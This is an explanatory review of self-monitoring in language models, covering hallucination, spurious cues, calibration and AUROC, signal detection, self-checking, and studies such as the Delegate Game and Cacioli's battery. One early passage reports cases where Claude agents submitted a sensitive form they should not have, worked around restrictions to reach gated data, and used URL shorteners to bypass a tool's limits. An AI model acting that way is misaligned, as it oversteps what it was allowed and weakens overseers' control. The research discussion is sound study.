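# Self-monitoring in language models: detecting hallucination, spurious reliance and unsafe plans from within

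## What self-monitoring is and how it is measured

Self-monitoring in a language model is the model's assessment of its own answer, reasoning or plan, whether or not it acts on that assessment. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to continue a passage one piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. These models write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so readers can't tell good answers from bad by the prose. If a model could tell them apart and report the result in time, people could focus their checking on the answers that need it. Psychologists call the human counterpart metacognition, and the field has borrowed most of its vocabulary from them, though loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition.

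The most obvious thing for a model to catch is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the model's input or knowledge. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They told the model to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

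A spurious association is a statistical link that predicts an answer in the training data without being the reason it is true. Spurious reliance is the use of such a link, or of an irrelevant cue, to produce an answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) changed the question "Where is Paris located?" to "Where is Paris undefined?", which has no answer, and looked for models that still reply "France" because the sentence has a familiar structure. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on data in which each subject area had its own grammatical pattern. When antonyms replaced key words, the models still gave the original answer at rates of 0.90 to 0.93. The rate fell to between 0.13 and 0.24 when random words filled the same pattern, which suggests that the models relied heavily on the pattern but not on it alone. Spurious reliance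 can also produce a correct answer, such as "France" for the original question, and a model that checked only whether its answer was true would then miss it.

The remaining target of self-monitoring is a plan that breaks a rule. Such plans arise with agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. An agent can do all this without any false belief about the world, so it has to compare its plan with the rule before it acts.

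### From hidden states to text

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a vector of numbers called the hidden state, or activation, drawing on the hidden states of earlier tokens. The last layer turns the newest hidden state into a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same answer, apart from the effects of small numerical differences. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so a model that spreads its probability over many dates can give three different birthdays in response to the same prompt.

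The log-probability of an answer is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the tokens it produced. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and the log-probability is about −1.02. Certainty would give 0, and less probable answers give more negative numbers. Log-probability takes the least computation of any confidence signal, but it measures how expected the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. A correct answer that can be phrased in twenty ways can score lower than a popular misconception with one stock phrasing, because its probability is split among the different phrasings.

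The generated text shows only the token selected at each step, so a token that had probability 0.95 looks the same as one that had probability 0.30. What the model computed about the alternatives remains in its hidden states. Much of the research on self-monitoring concerns what other information those states contain and whether the model can use it when writing later tokens.

### Monitoring and control

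Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided thinking into an object level, which does a task such as recalling a name, and a meta-level, which keeps a model of how the task is going. Monitoring gives the meta-level information about the object level. Through control, the meta-level starts, continues or stops an action at the object level. Control alone yields no information about the object level. Monitoring can also occur without control, as in their diagram of a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but no power over it.

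People do both imperfectly. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but then recalled only 49% of them. The two psychologists therefore treated a person's self-report as an instrument whose accuracy and distortions need measuring, much as an optician treats a telescope. The same caution applies when a model writes "I am 90% sure".

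Several groups have applied the scheme to language models. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) treats attempts at a problem as the object level, asks the model before each problem whether it expects to know the answer, and uses a learned rule to decide what to do with the reply. The premise is that monitoring is useful only if something acts on it.

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested whether monitoring and control are coupled in 20 models. After each answer, the model chose to keep or withdraw it, and the main statistic was the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a difference of 39 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers, right or wrong, for a difference of −1 point. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all were correct. These results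 come from single runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The Gemini pattern is consistent with monitoring without control, as Cacioli says, but keep-or-withdraw choices cannot distinguish that from a model having no information about its errors.

### Present, used and reported

The sentence "the model knows it is wrong" can therefore mean at least three things, and papers often run them together.

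Self-monitoring can mean that a model's hidden states contain information such as whether its answer is right. Researchers test for this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict it. A successful probe shows that an outsider with access to the network can read the information, but the model itself may not use it.

It can mean that the model *uses* the information, so that its answer, refusal or choice of action depends on that information. Researchers test this by intervening on the model. In activation patching, for instance, they replace hidden states from one run with those from another and see how the output changes.

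Self-monitoring can also mean that the model *reports* the information by stating that it is unsure, that it relied on a cue, or that it broke an instruction. Testing a report requires comparing it with what happened. This is easy when the question is whether the model got a birthday right, but hard when the question is whether it relied on a cue.

A model cannot act on information it has not computed, so use requires presence. Otherwise, each claim can be true without the others. A model can decline a question without accurately reporting why. It can also write "I am 90% sure" because people often write that, without any internal estimate to support the number. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviewed comparisons in which confidence computed from token probabilities usually separated right answers from wrong ones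 better than confidence the model stated in words, so models leave some of the information present in them unreported. Liu and colleagues also found that models often contain information that predicts success but do not adapt their behaviour to it.

How much each gap matters depends on what the system is used for. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that a system that decides alone only needs to assess its uncertainty and adjust to it, while one that advises a person must also communicate it. In the birthday question, it is enough for the model to decline to guess. In the Paris question, the user cannot see which cue drove the answer, so only a report from the model would help.

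Probes and patching require access to a model's weights, and most such work uses open models of 70 billion parameters or fewer, but anyone can ask a commercial model for a report. As a result, evidence that information is present in a model and evidence that a model can report it often come from different models, and combining the two requires assuming that the models are alike.

### Before, during and after an answer

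Nelson and Narens also distinguished judgments made before a response from those made after it. People can often tell that they know an answer before they can retrieve it, as quiz-show contestants do when they press the buzzer. For a model, the equivalent of this earlier judgment is a check made from the question alone.

Cacioli tested this by having models choose, before answering, whether to answer directly for full credit if right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the 20 models at withdrawing wrong answers afterwards, answered directly 98.6% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for a hint on 13.9% of items. Cacioli concludes that Sonnet monitors but does not regulate. The payoffs weaken that conclusion, because a hint can earn at most half a point, so answering directly has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right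 is above one half. Sonnet's average score on the task was 0.91, so a model that was excellent at predicting whether it would be right might have made nearly the same choices.

Checks during an answer apply mostly to models that write out their reasoning, where researchers can compare the model's confidence at each step with a label for whether the step was sound. Checks after the answer are the most common. The model may rate its confidence, decide whether to keep or withdraw the answer, or admit a fault, as in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), which trained models to report when they had broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. A model that checks afterwards can reread its answer, which makes the task easier but also makes it less clear that the model is consulting anything internal. Timing also affects how useful a check is. A late warning about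 a birthday still helps if the reader has not yet used the date, but a warning after a form has been submitted can only report the problem.

### Calibration error and AUROC

When a model attaches a confidence score to every answer, two properties of those scores matter, and a model can have either without the other.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a model says 75% on many questions, 75% of those answers should be correct. To compute the calibration error, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) gives the standard formula, for *N* answers in *B* bins with *n_b* answers in bin *b*:

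$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b) \rvert$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. More generally, AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so it can evaluate probes as well as stated confidence.

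Two imaginary models, Flat and Split, each answer 100 questions and get 75 right. Flat outputs 75% confidence for every answer. Split outputs 95% for every right answer and 85% for every wrong one.

| | Flat | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 75 right answers | 75% | 95% |
| Confidence on the 25 wrong answers | 75% | 85% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

Flat has one occupied bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so its calibration error is zero. Its 75 right and 25 wrong answers form 1,875 pairs, all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Split has two occupied bins. Every answer in the 0.95 bin is right, which gives a gap of 0.05 with weight 0.75, and every answer in the 0.85 bin is wrong, which gives a gap of 0.85 with weight 0.25. Its calibration error is therefore 0.0375 + 0.2125 = 0.25. Bins wide enough to hold both groups would reduce this to 0.175, the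 difference between the average confidence of 92.5% and the accuracy of 75%, so calibration errors from papers that use different bins are not directly comparable.

Flat helps someone decide whether to use the model at all, because it shows that a quarter of the answers will be wrong, but it doesn't help find them. Split is good for triage, since rechecking every answer rated below 90% catches all 25 errors without rechecking any correct answers. But its numbers are dangerous to take at face value, because a user who trusts them would expect only seven or eight errors in the hundred and would accept answers rated 85%, all of which are wrong.

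Split is also easier to repair. With some graded answers, an engineer can relabel 95% as "right" and 85% as "wrong", which removes the calibration error as long as the pattern holds on new questions. Relabelling cannot repair Flat. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) makes the same point with a model that always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time. Ranking by calibration error favours this model, although its confidence carries no information about which answers are correct. Real models fall in between. Steyvers and Peters report that GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions and was also overconfident.

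### Sensitivity and bias in yes-or-no judgments

Many tests ask for a plain yes or no: is this answer wrong, did you break a rule? Here signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint stimuli, supplies two numbers. The hit rate (HR) is the share of "yes" responses when yes is correct, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of "yes" responses when it is not. With *z* as the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution,

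$$d' = z(\mathrm{HR}) - z(\mathrm{FAR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(\mathrm{HR}) + z(\mathrm{FAR})\bigr)$$

Sensitivity, *d'*, measures how well the responses separate the two kinds of case, and is zero when they don't separate them at all. The criterion, *c*, measures bias, and is negative when the bias is toward saying yes and positive when it is toward saying no.

In the earlier example of 25 wrong and 75 right answers, a model that flags 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones has a *d'* of about 1.68 and a *c* of 0. If the same model's threshold for flagging is lowered so that it flags about 95% of the wrong answers and half of the right ones, *d'* stays about the same while *c* drops to about −0.84. The model then catches about 24 errors instead of 20, but raises about 37 false alarms instead of 15. A model that flags 95% of all answers, regardless of whether they are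 correct, also catches about 24 errors, but its *d'* is zero. A detection rate is therefore nearly worthless when published without its false-alarm rate.

The criterion can also show that a model acts on its uncertainty without reporting it. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 simple two-way classification tasks and told them in the prompt that one kind of mistake was especially risky. GPT-5's criterion moved below −0.6 or above +0.6 depending on which response carried the risk, always towards the safer one. Switching answers at random would have lowered *d'*, but *d'* showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons across the three models, which suggests that the models switched mainly on doubtful cases.

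A model that is better at a task has more evidence to use when it rates its confidence, so its AUROC rises even if it is no better at judging itself. Servajean and Servajean correct for this with meta-*d'*, the *d'* that an ideal observer would have needed on the task to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-*d'* by the model's actual *d'* gives the share of the available evidence reflected in the ratings. This ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90 for the three models. The correction can reverse a ranking. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on sentiment classification than Mistral had on telling spoken from written sentences, but a lower ratio. The method suits two-way choices best, and most studies of open-ended answers still use AUROC.

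A ratio above 1 would mean that the confidence contained information that had not gone into the answer. Theorists call a confidence signal first-order if it reuses the evidence that produced the answer, and second-order if it comes from a partly independent evaluation, which can disagree with the answer. Steyvers and Peters suspect that language models may not form second-order signals unless their design or the prompt calls for it. Privileged access is a stricter notion, meaning self-knowledge that no one could obtain from the input or output text alone. For example, anyone who reads three different birthdays for one man can see that DeepSeek-V3 was guessing, so the model could correctly say the same after rereading its answers, without privileged access.

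## Theoretical arguments for and against an internal error signal

People often notice their own mistakes right after making them, before anyone tells them. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) gives a mathematical account of how this is possible, which researchers have since applied to language models. In its standard example, a person watches a display and says whether it is moving left or right. The true direction is coded as −1 for left and +1 for right, and the person's brain receives a noisy sample of it. The person answers "right" if the sample is above zero and "left" otherwise. Confidence is the probability that the answer is correct, given whatever evidence the person can use when rating their confidence.

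In the first-order model, the same sample determines both the answer and the confidence in it. A sample of +0.5, with noise of standard deviation 1, makes rightward motion 73% likely, so the person answers "right" with 73% confidence. Confidence falls towards 50% as the sample approaches zero, but it can't go lower, because a sample that favoured left would have produced the answer "left". Fleming and Daw count an error as detected when the person thinks another answer is more likely to be correct. With two options, that requires confidence below 50%, which a first-order system never reaches.

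Evidence that arrives after an answer can convince a person that the answer was wrong. Suppose the person answers "rightward" after a sample of 0.5, and a second, independent sample of −1.2 then arrives. The samples sum to −0.7, which lowers the probability of rightward motion to 20%. Fleming and Daw call this the postdecisional model. In their second-order model, confidence is based on a separate noisy sample, and the person cannot consult the sample that drove the answer. The person must infer how good the decision was from the confidence sample, the answer given and the usual reliability of both samples, which is the same calculation as judging somebody else's answer.

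The model implies that a person's own answer counts as evidence, so people should judge their own accuracy better after responding than before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments in which they did. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after responding, but only one of the two experiments found this.

The number of errors a second-order system detects depends on the correlation between its two samples. As the correlation approaches 1, if both samples are equally noisy, the system reduces to a first-order one and detects no errors.

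All three models produce lower confidence on wrong answers than on right ones, so an AUROC above 0.5 is not evidence of a second evaluation. A ratio of meta-*d'* to *d'* above 1 would be better evidence, because such ratios occurred alongside error detection in Fleming and Daw's simulations. The ratios that Servajean and Servajean measured in language models were all below 1, which is compatible with a system with or without a second evaluation.

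### Recall and recognition

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) applied the argument to language models, with the log-probability of the answer as the first-order signal. They argue that under greedy decoding this signal is by definition highest for the chosen answer, so a model with no other signal could not detect that it had made a mistake.

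Proponents of an internal error signal compare a model's second evaluation, made after the answer is complete, to recognition. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. Generating an answer resembles recall because the subject of the question activates a stored association, and the log-probability measures how strongly it does so. After the answer, the model can assess whether it fits the question, because the hidden states at later tokens can draw on both. A model that has named the wrong author for a novel might use that name to retrieve what the author did write.

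This makes a second-order signal plausible, but a network could also run the same lookup twice and get the same result. Kumaran and colleagues tested for such a signal by probing and patching the hidden state just after the answer.

### Low confidence without a better answer

The floor of 50% applies only to choices between two options. If a model's most probable birthday for someone has a probability of 0.3, and its probabilities are calibrated, the date is wrong seven times out of ten. A first-order system can report that its answer is probably wrong, or decline to answer. In Kumaran and colleagues' own data, the log-probabilities of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, separated right from wrong answers to trivia questions with an AUROC of 0.76. But a first-order system has no grounds for changing its answer to another date, because every other date has a probability below 0.3.

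The claim about greedy decoding also needs a qualification, because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable answer. Suppose the first token of a two-token answer is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The most probable continuation of A has probability 0.5, and that of B has 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces an answer with probability 0.30, although the best answer starting with B has probability 0.36. If the model generated both answers and compared their ordinary log-probabilities, the one starting with B would score higher.

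Sampling makes this more common, since it can pick a date with probability 0.1 when another had 0.3. So a model that replaces a wrong answer with a better one may not have used a second-order signal. The gap is probably small in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, which used greedy decoding and typically had answers of one to three tokens.

### Hallucination as misclassification

Kalai and colleagues made a statistical argument about base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. They compared generating statements with classifying them as valid or invalid. A model that generates only valid statements must in effect classify every candidate correctly, so generating valid statements is at least as hard as classifying statements.

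To make this precise, they divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. Half of the classifier's test cases come from the same distribution as the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. The language model itself serves as the classifier. It counts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors in the set. Then

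$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test cases that the classifier gets wrong. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one true date and 364 false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to them. Training on text pushes δ towards zero, because whenever δ is not zero, scaling the model's probabilities for those statements up or down would improve its predictions.

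If the classifier got 10% of the test cases wrong, |*V*|/|*E*| were 1/364 and δ were zero, at least 19.7% of the statements the model generated would be errors. The bound doubles the classifier's error rate because each kind of mistake can occur in only half of the test cases. The model gives each false statement that the classifier accepts a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it generates these statements at least as often as their share of *E*. Valid statements that the classifier rejects have probabilities below that threshold. A calibrated model puts as much total probability on statements below the threshold as the training distribution does, but the valid statements there can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of it, and the rest falls on errors.

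Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The classifier in this argument is a first-order signal, since it uses only the model's own probabilities. The inequality shows that a calibrated base model will make errors wherever those probabilities fail to separate true statements from false ones. The model can still have a sign that it is guessing. For example, a calibrated model that knows nothing about someone's birthday gives every date a low probability, and the low probability of the date it produces indicates that the answer may be wrong.

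Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common view that hallucinations are inevitable. A system could avoid them by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums with a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Their inequality implies that this system could not also be calibrated in the sense of δ, so training on text alone would probably not produce it.

The assumption of error-free training text matters more for self-monitoring than for the bound. *Innovation (2026)* points out that the earlier framework of Kalai and Santosh Vempala treats whatever the distribution of documents contains as fact. The newer paper separates valid statements from errors, but it still assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text repeats misconceptions, and a model can learn to give them high probability. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it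 to raise error rates further. It also removes the internal sign of an error, because a model that has read a misconception many times does not repeat it with the uncertainty of a guess.

### Grading that rewards guessing

After learning from text, a model could learn to say "I don't know" when it assigns no answer a high probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most of these tests, including nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so a model that guesses when unsure ranks above one that knows the same things but abstains.

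Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and to deduct *t*/(1−*t*) points for an error, with zero for "I don't know". An answer that has probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points (the September 2025 version of the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain. An error costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9, and a threshold of zero gives ordinary grading.

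The penalty changes when answering is worthwhile, but it gives a model no new information about whether its answer is right. In signal detection theory, this shifts the criterion without changing *d'*. The argument therefore explains how a model could contain a usable error signal and still not report it.

The proof concerns which response scores best, and it doesn't establish that grading causes models to guess. Testing that would mean training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. OpenAI's data on GPT-4 are suggestive, since the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards, but that training also changed much else. Kalai and colleagues moved the causal claim into the title of the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes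 hallucinations*.

### Checking an answer with the same weights

If judging a statement is easier than producing one, a model could catch its own errors by rereading its answers. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives a reason to expect judging to be easier for factual questions. Verifying a statement requires a choice between "true" and "false", while generating one requires choosing a sequence of tokens from the whole vocabulary.

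In one experiment, eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters were trained on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested after each pass through the data. The models learned to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the right answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly. A model can thus use the same weights to correctly check a fact that it fails to generate.

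In that experiment, however, the researchers supplied the wrong answers. A model that checks its own work faces errors that are harder to catch, because it has just produced each of them as a likely answer. Davidson and colleagues also found that after they retrained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models generated the new answer but, when checking, accepted both the new and old answers as correct.

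The main objection to self-checking is that a checker with the same weights has learned the same errors. A model that has learned the wrong capital for a country will give it as an answer and then mark it correct. In Fleming and Daw's terms, the correlation between the signal behind the answer and the signal behind the check is close to 1.

Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions wrong, and its self-check catches 80% of the errors that were guesses but none that rest on a false belief. If all 25 were guesses, it would catch 20. If 15 rested on false beliefs, it would catch 8, and repeating the check would not catch any of those 15. The objection is weaker for invented birthdays, because the checker doesn't need the correct date. It only has to detect that the model had no good evidence for the one it gave.

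Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested the objection on six small open models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers when asked in a fresh context whether they were correct. To check whether the models were simply lenient, the researchers also had each one judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had produced them. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when it was the model's own, after adjustment for lenient checkers and for errors that are hard for any checker to spot. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the problem again didn't help much, since it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time. Medical images are a hard case, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images.

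A similar pattern appears in text, but its cause is less certain. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models and measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers a checker model accepted. The gain was smallest when a model checked itself and grew as the checker became less like the solver. Shared beliefs would explain this, but so would checking that the solver did while writing its solution. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, which left fewer errors for a separate check to find.

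A model may also do poorly at catching its own errors because those errors are hard to spot. In *Hard2Verify (2025)*, which tests step-by-step checking of advanced mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions.

Catching a flaw in a proof seems to take much of the same ability as avoiding it, so checking is not always a separate and easier skill. *AdvancedMathBench (2026)* compared proving and checking on 31 problems and found that models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.784. The correlation between proving and overall checking was only 0.214, partly because GPT-5.5, a strong prover, also rejected many valid proofs.

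A checker with the same weights as the generator can still do better if it has something the generator lacked. *VeriHarness (2026)* lists several advantages: the checker can compare conflicting attempts, concentrate on a single claim, look up a source, or follow checks drawn from past failures. Looking up a source resembles the new sample in the postdecisional model, so success that way is little evidence about an error signal inside the network. Jin and colleagues found that asking a narrower question, which adds no outside evidence, helps somewhat. They had the model name the smallest visible difference between its answer and a rival, then had a fresh copy look for that feature without seeing either answer. This overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones.

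## Behavioural tests of confidence and self-correction

The most direct way to test self-monitoring is to ask a model whether its answer is right, or to give it a choice that it can make well only if it can tell. These tests can show that a model's statements or choices vary with its accuracy, but they show less about where the information comes from.

### P(True) and P(IK)

Two measures from 2022 still shape this work. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any training as assistants. To measure P(True), they had the model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its answer as a proposal and had it choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "(A)".

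Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers in general, on tasks from trivia to programming. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) was typically close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. On short-answer tasks, showing the model several of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, though any reader could also use disagreement among the attempts to judge an answer.

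Models of every size distinguished right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written the answers. This fits the argument that a model's own errors look especially plausible to it, although smaller models' errors may also be more obvious.

When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can be good at weighing concrete options against each other without being able to tell that all of them are wrong. This matters for hallucination because, to avoid inventing a birthday, a model would need to recognise that none of its candidate answers is good enough.

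P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is an estimate from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and marked the answers. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the share that was right, so a question with 20 right answers had a target of two thirds. To see whether the skill transferred, they tried the trained model on other tasks, and compared it with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming together. The AUROCs for the largest model were:

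| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Neither version had trained on the maths word problems. Trivia training transferred well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks, and calibration transferred worse than ranking. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave uniformly low scores, so a system that abstained below a fixed P(IK) threshold would have declined nearly every item.

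P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model had a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when the prompt included the Wikipedia article with the answer.

### Inferring confidence from choices

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, inferred models' confidence from their choices to avoid relying on their self-reports. Psychologists do the same with animals that can opt out of a difficult trial. The study covered 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.

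In the Delegate Game, the prompt opens with 50 questions that the model and a fictitious teammate have already answered, with the teammate's answers marked. The model then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible for the team. A model with a usable confidence signal should keep the questions it would get right and give the teammate the others. To find out which ones it would get right, Ackerman first asked it the same questions in a baseline test. The questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version.

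A model could also do well by delegating questions that look hard. To allow for this, Ackerman computed partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related after removing the influence of other variables. The controls included the subject, the type of answer, the length of the question, the share of characters that were not letters and, for the science questions, a human rating of difficulty. For models that return token probabilities, Ackerman also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer and added its estimate as a control.

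With these controls, the partial correlation between baseline correctness and the decision to answer was never above 0.3, so baseline correctness accounted for at most 9% of the variation that the controls left unexplained. Many models had a correlation reliably above zero on at least one of the four question sets, but few did on all of them. Newer models generally did better.

Baseline correctness is a crude stand-in for confidence, because a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the answer options in the baseline test. The partial correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so some models' decisions depended on something related to their token probabilities. This might have happened without any separate assessment of confidence, because a high probability for one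 answer leaves less for the "delegate" token. The correlation was weaker but generally remained for the models tested on a version in which they first chose only whether to answer or delegate.

Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as these measures of confidence did. Nearly 30% of the cues that reliably predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated factual questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Asking models how confident they were gave even worse results. In most comparisons, their stated confidence followed surface cues more closely than their game decisions did, and followed entropy less closely.

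Some models were also reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record. GPT-5 was the most reluctant. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team ever scored higher than its better member would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones.

The models' explanations were a poor guide to these decisions. When Claude Opus 4.1 was not restricted to a one-letter reply, it sometimes justified its choice by citing its score in the opening round, which the prompt had not given. It put this score at 22%, 36% and 64% on different questions.

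Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model is given a question from the baseline test, told that its earlier answer was wrong, and asked for a different one without being shown that answer. Because any change of wording alters some answers, Ackerman compared the results with those from a neutral prompt saying the earlier response had been lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best achieved only about half of the possible increase.

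Models could also change more answers by picking at random, choosing implausible options or making their choices noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain. When they changed an answer, they favoured the option that had been second most probable in the baseline test. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the two games, found that GPT-4o chose this option for 43.5% of the answers it changed on science questions and 73.1% on factual ones, while a random choice among the three remaining options would give 33%.

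Two points weaken the case for self-prediction. First, a model might treat "your answer was wrong" as a hint that the most obvious option is wrong, and move to the next most plausible one without predicting its own behaviour. Second, the models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain in the baseline test. If they had been predicting their own answers, the confident ones should have been the easiest to predict and therefore to avoid.

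### Withdrawing an answer or standing behind it

Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery of April 2026, the source of the earlier results on keeping and withdrawing answers, has 524 items across six kinds of task, including learning invented categories, social reasoning and comparing numbers. In five of the tasks, the model chooses after each answer whether to bet that it is correct. Averaged over these five tasks, eight of the 20 models withdrew wrong answers at least 15 percentage points more often than right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, three other Gemini models and Qwen 80B Think kept nearly every answer, right or wrong. Cacioli uses thresholds to group the models, and moving these thresholds by five points reclassifies about half of the models.

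Scores on individual tasks can depend on very few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average difference, at 39 points, but this would fall to 26 without the number tasks, where its difference was 93 points. It answered 86 of the 88 number items correctly (97.7%), then withdrew both of its wrong answers and six of its right ones.

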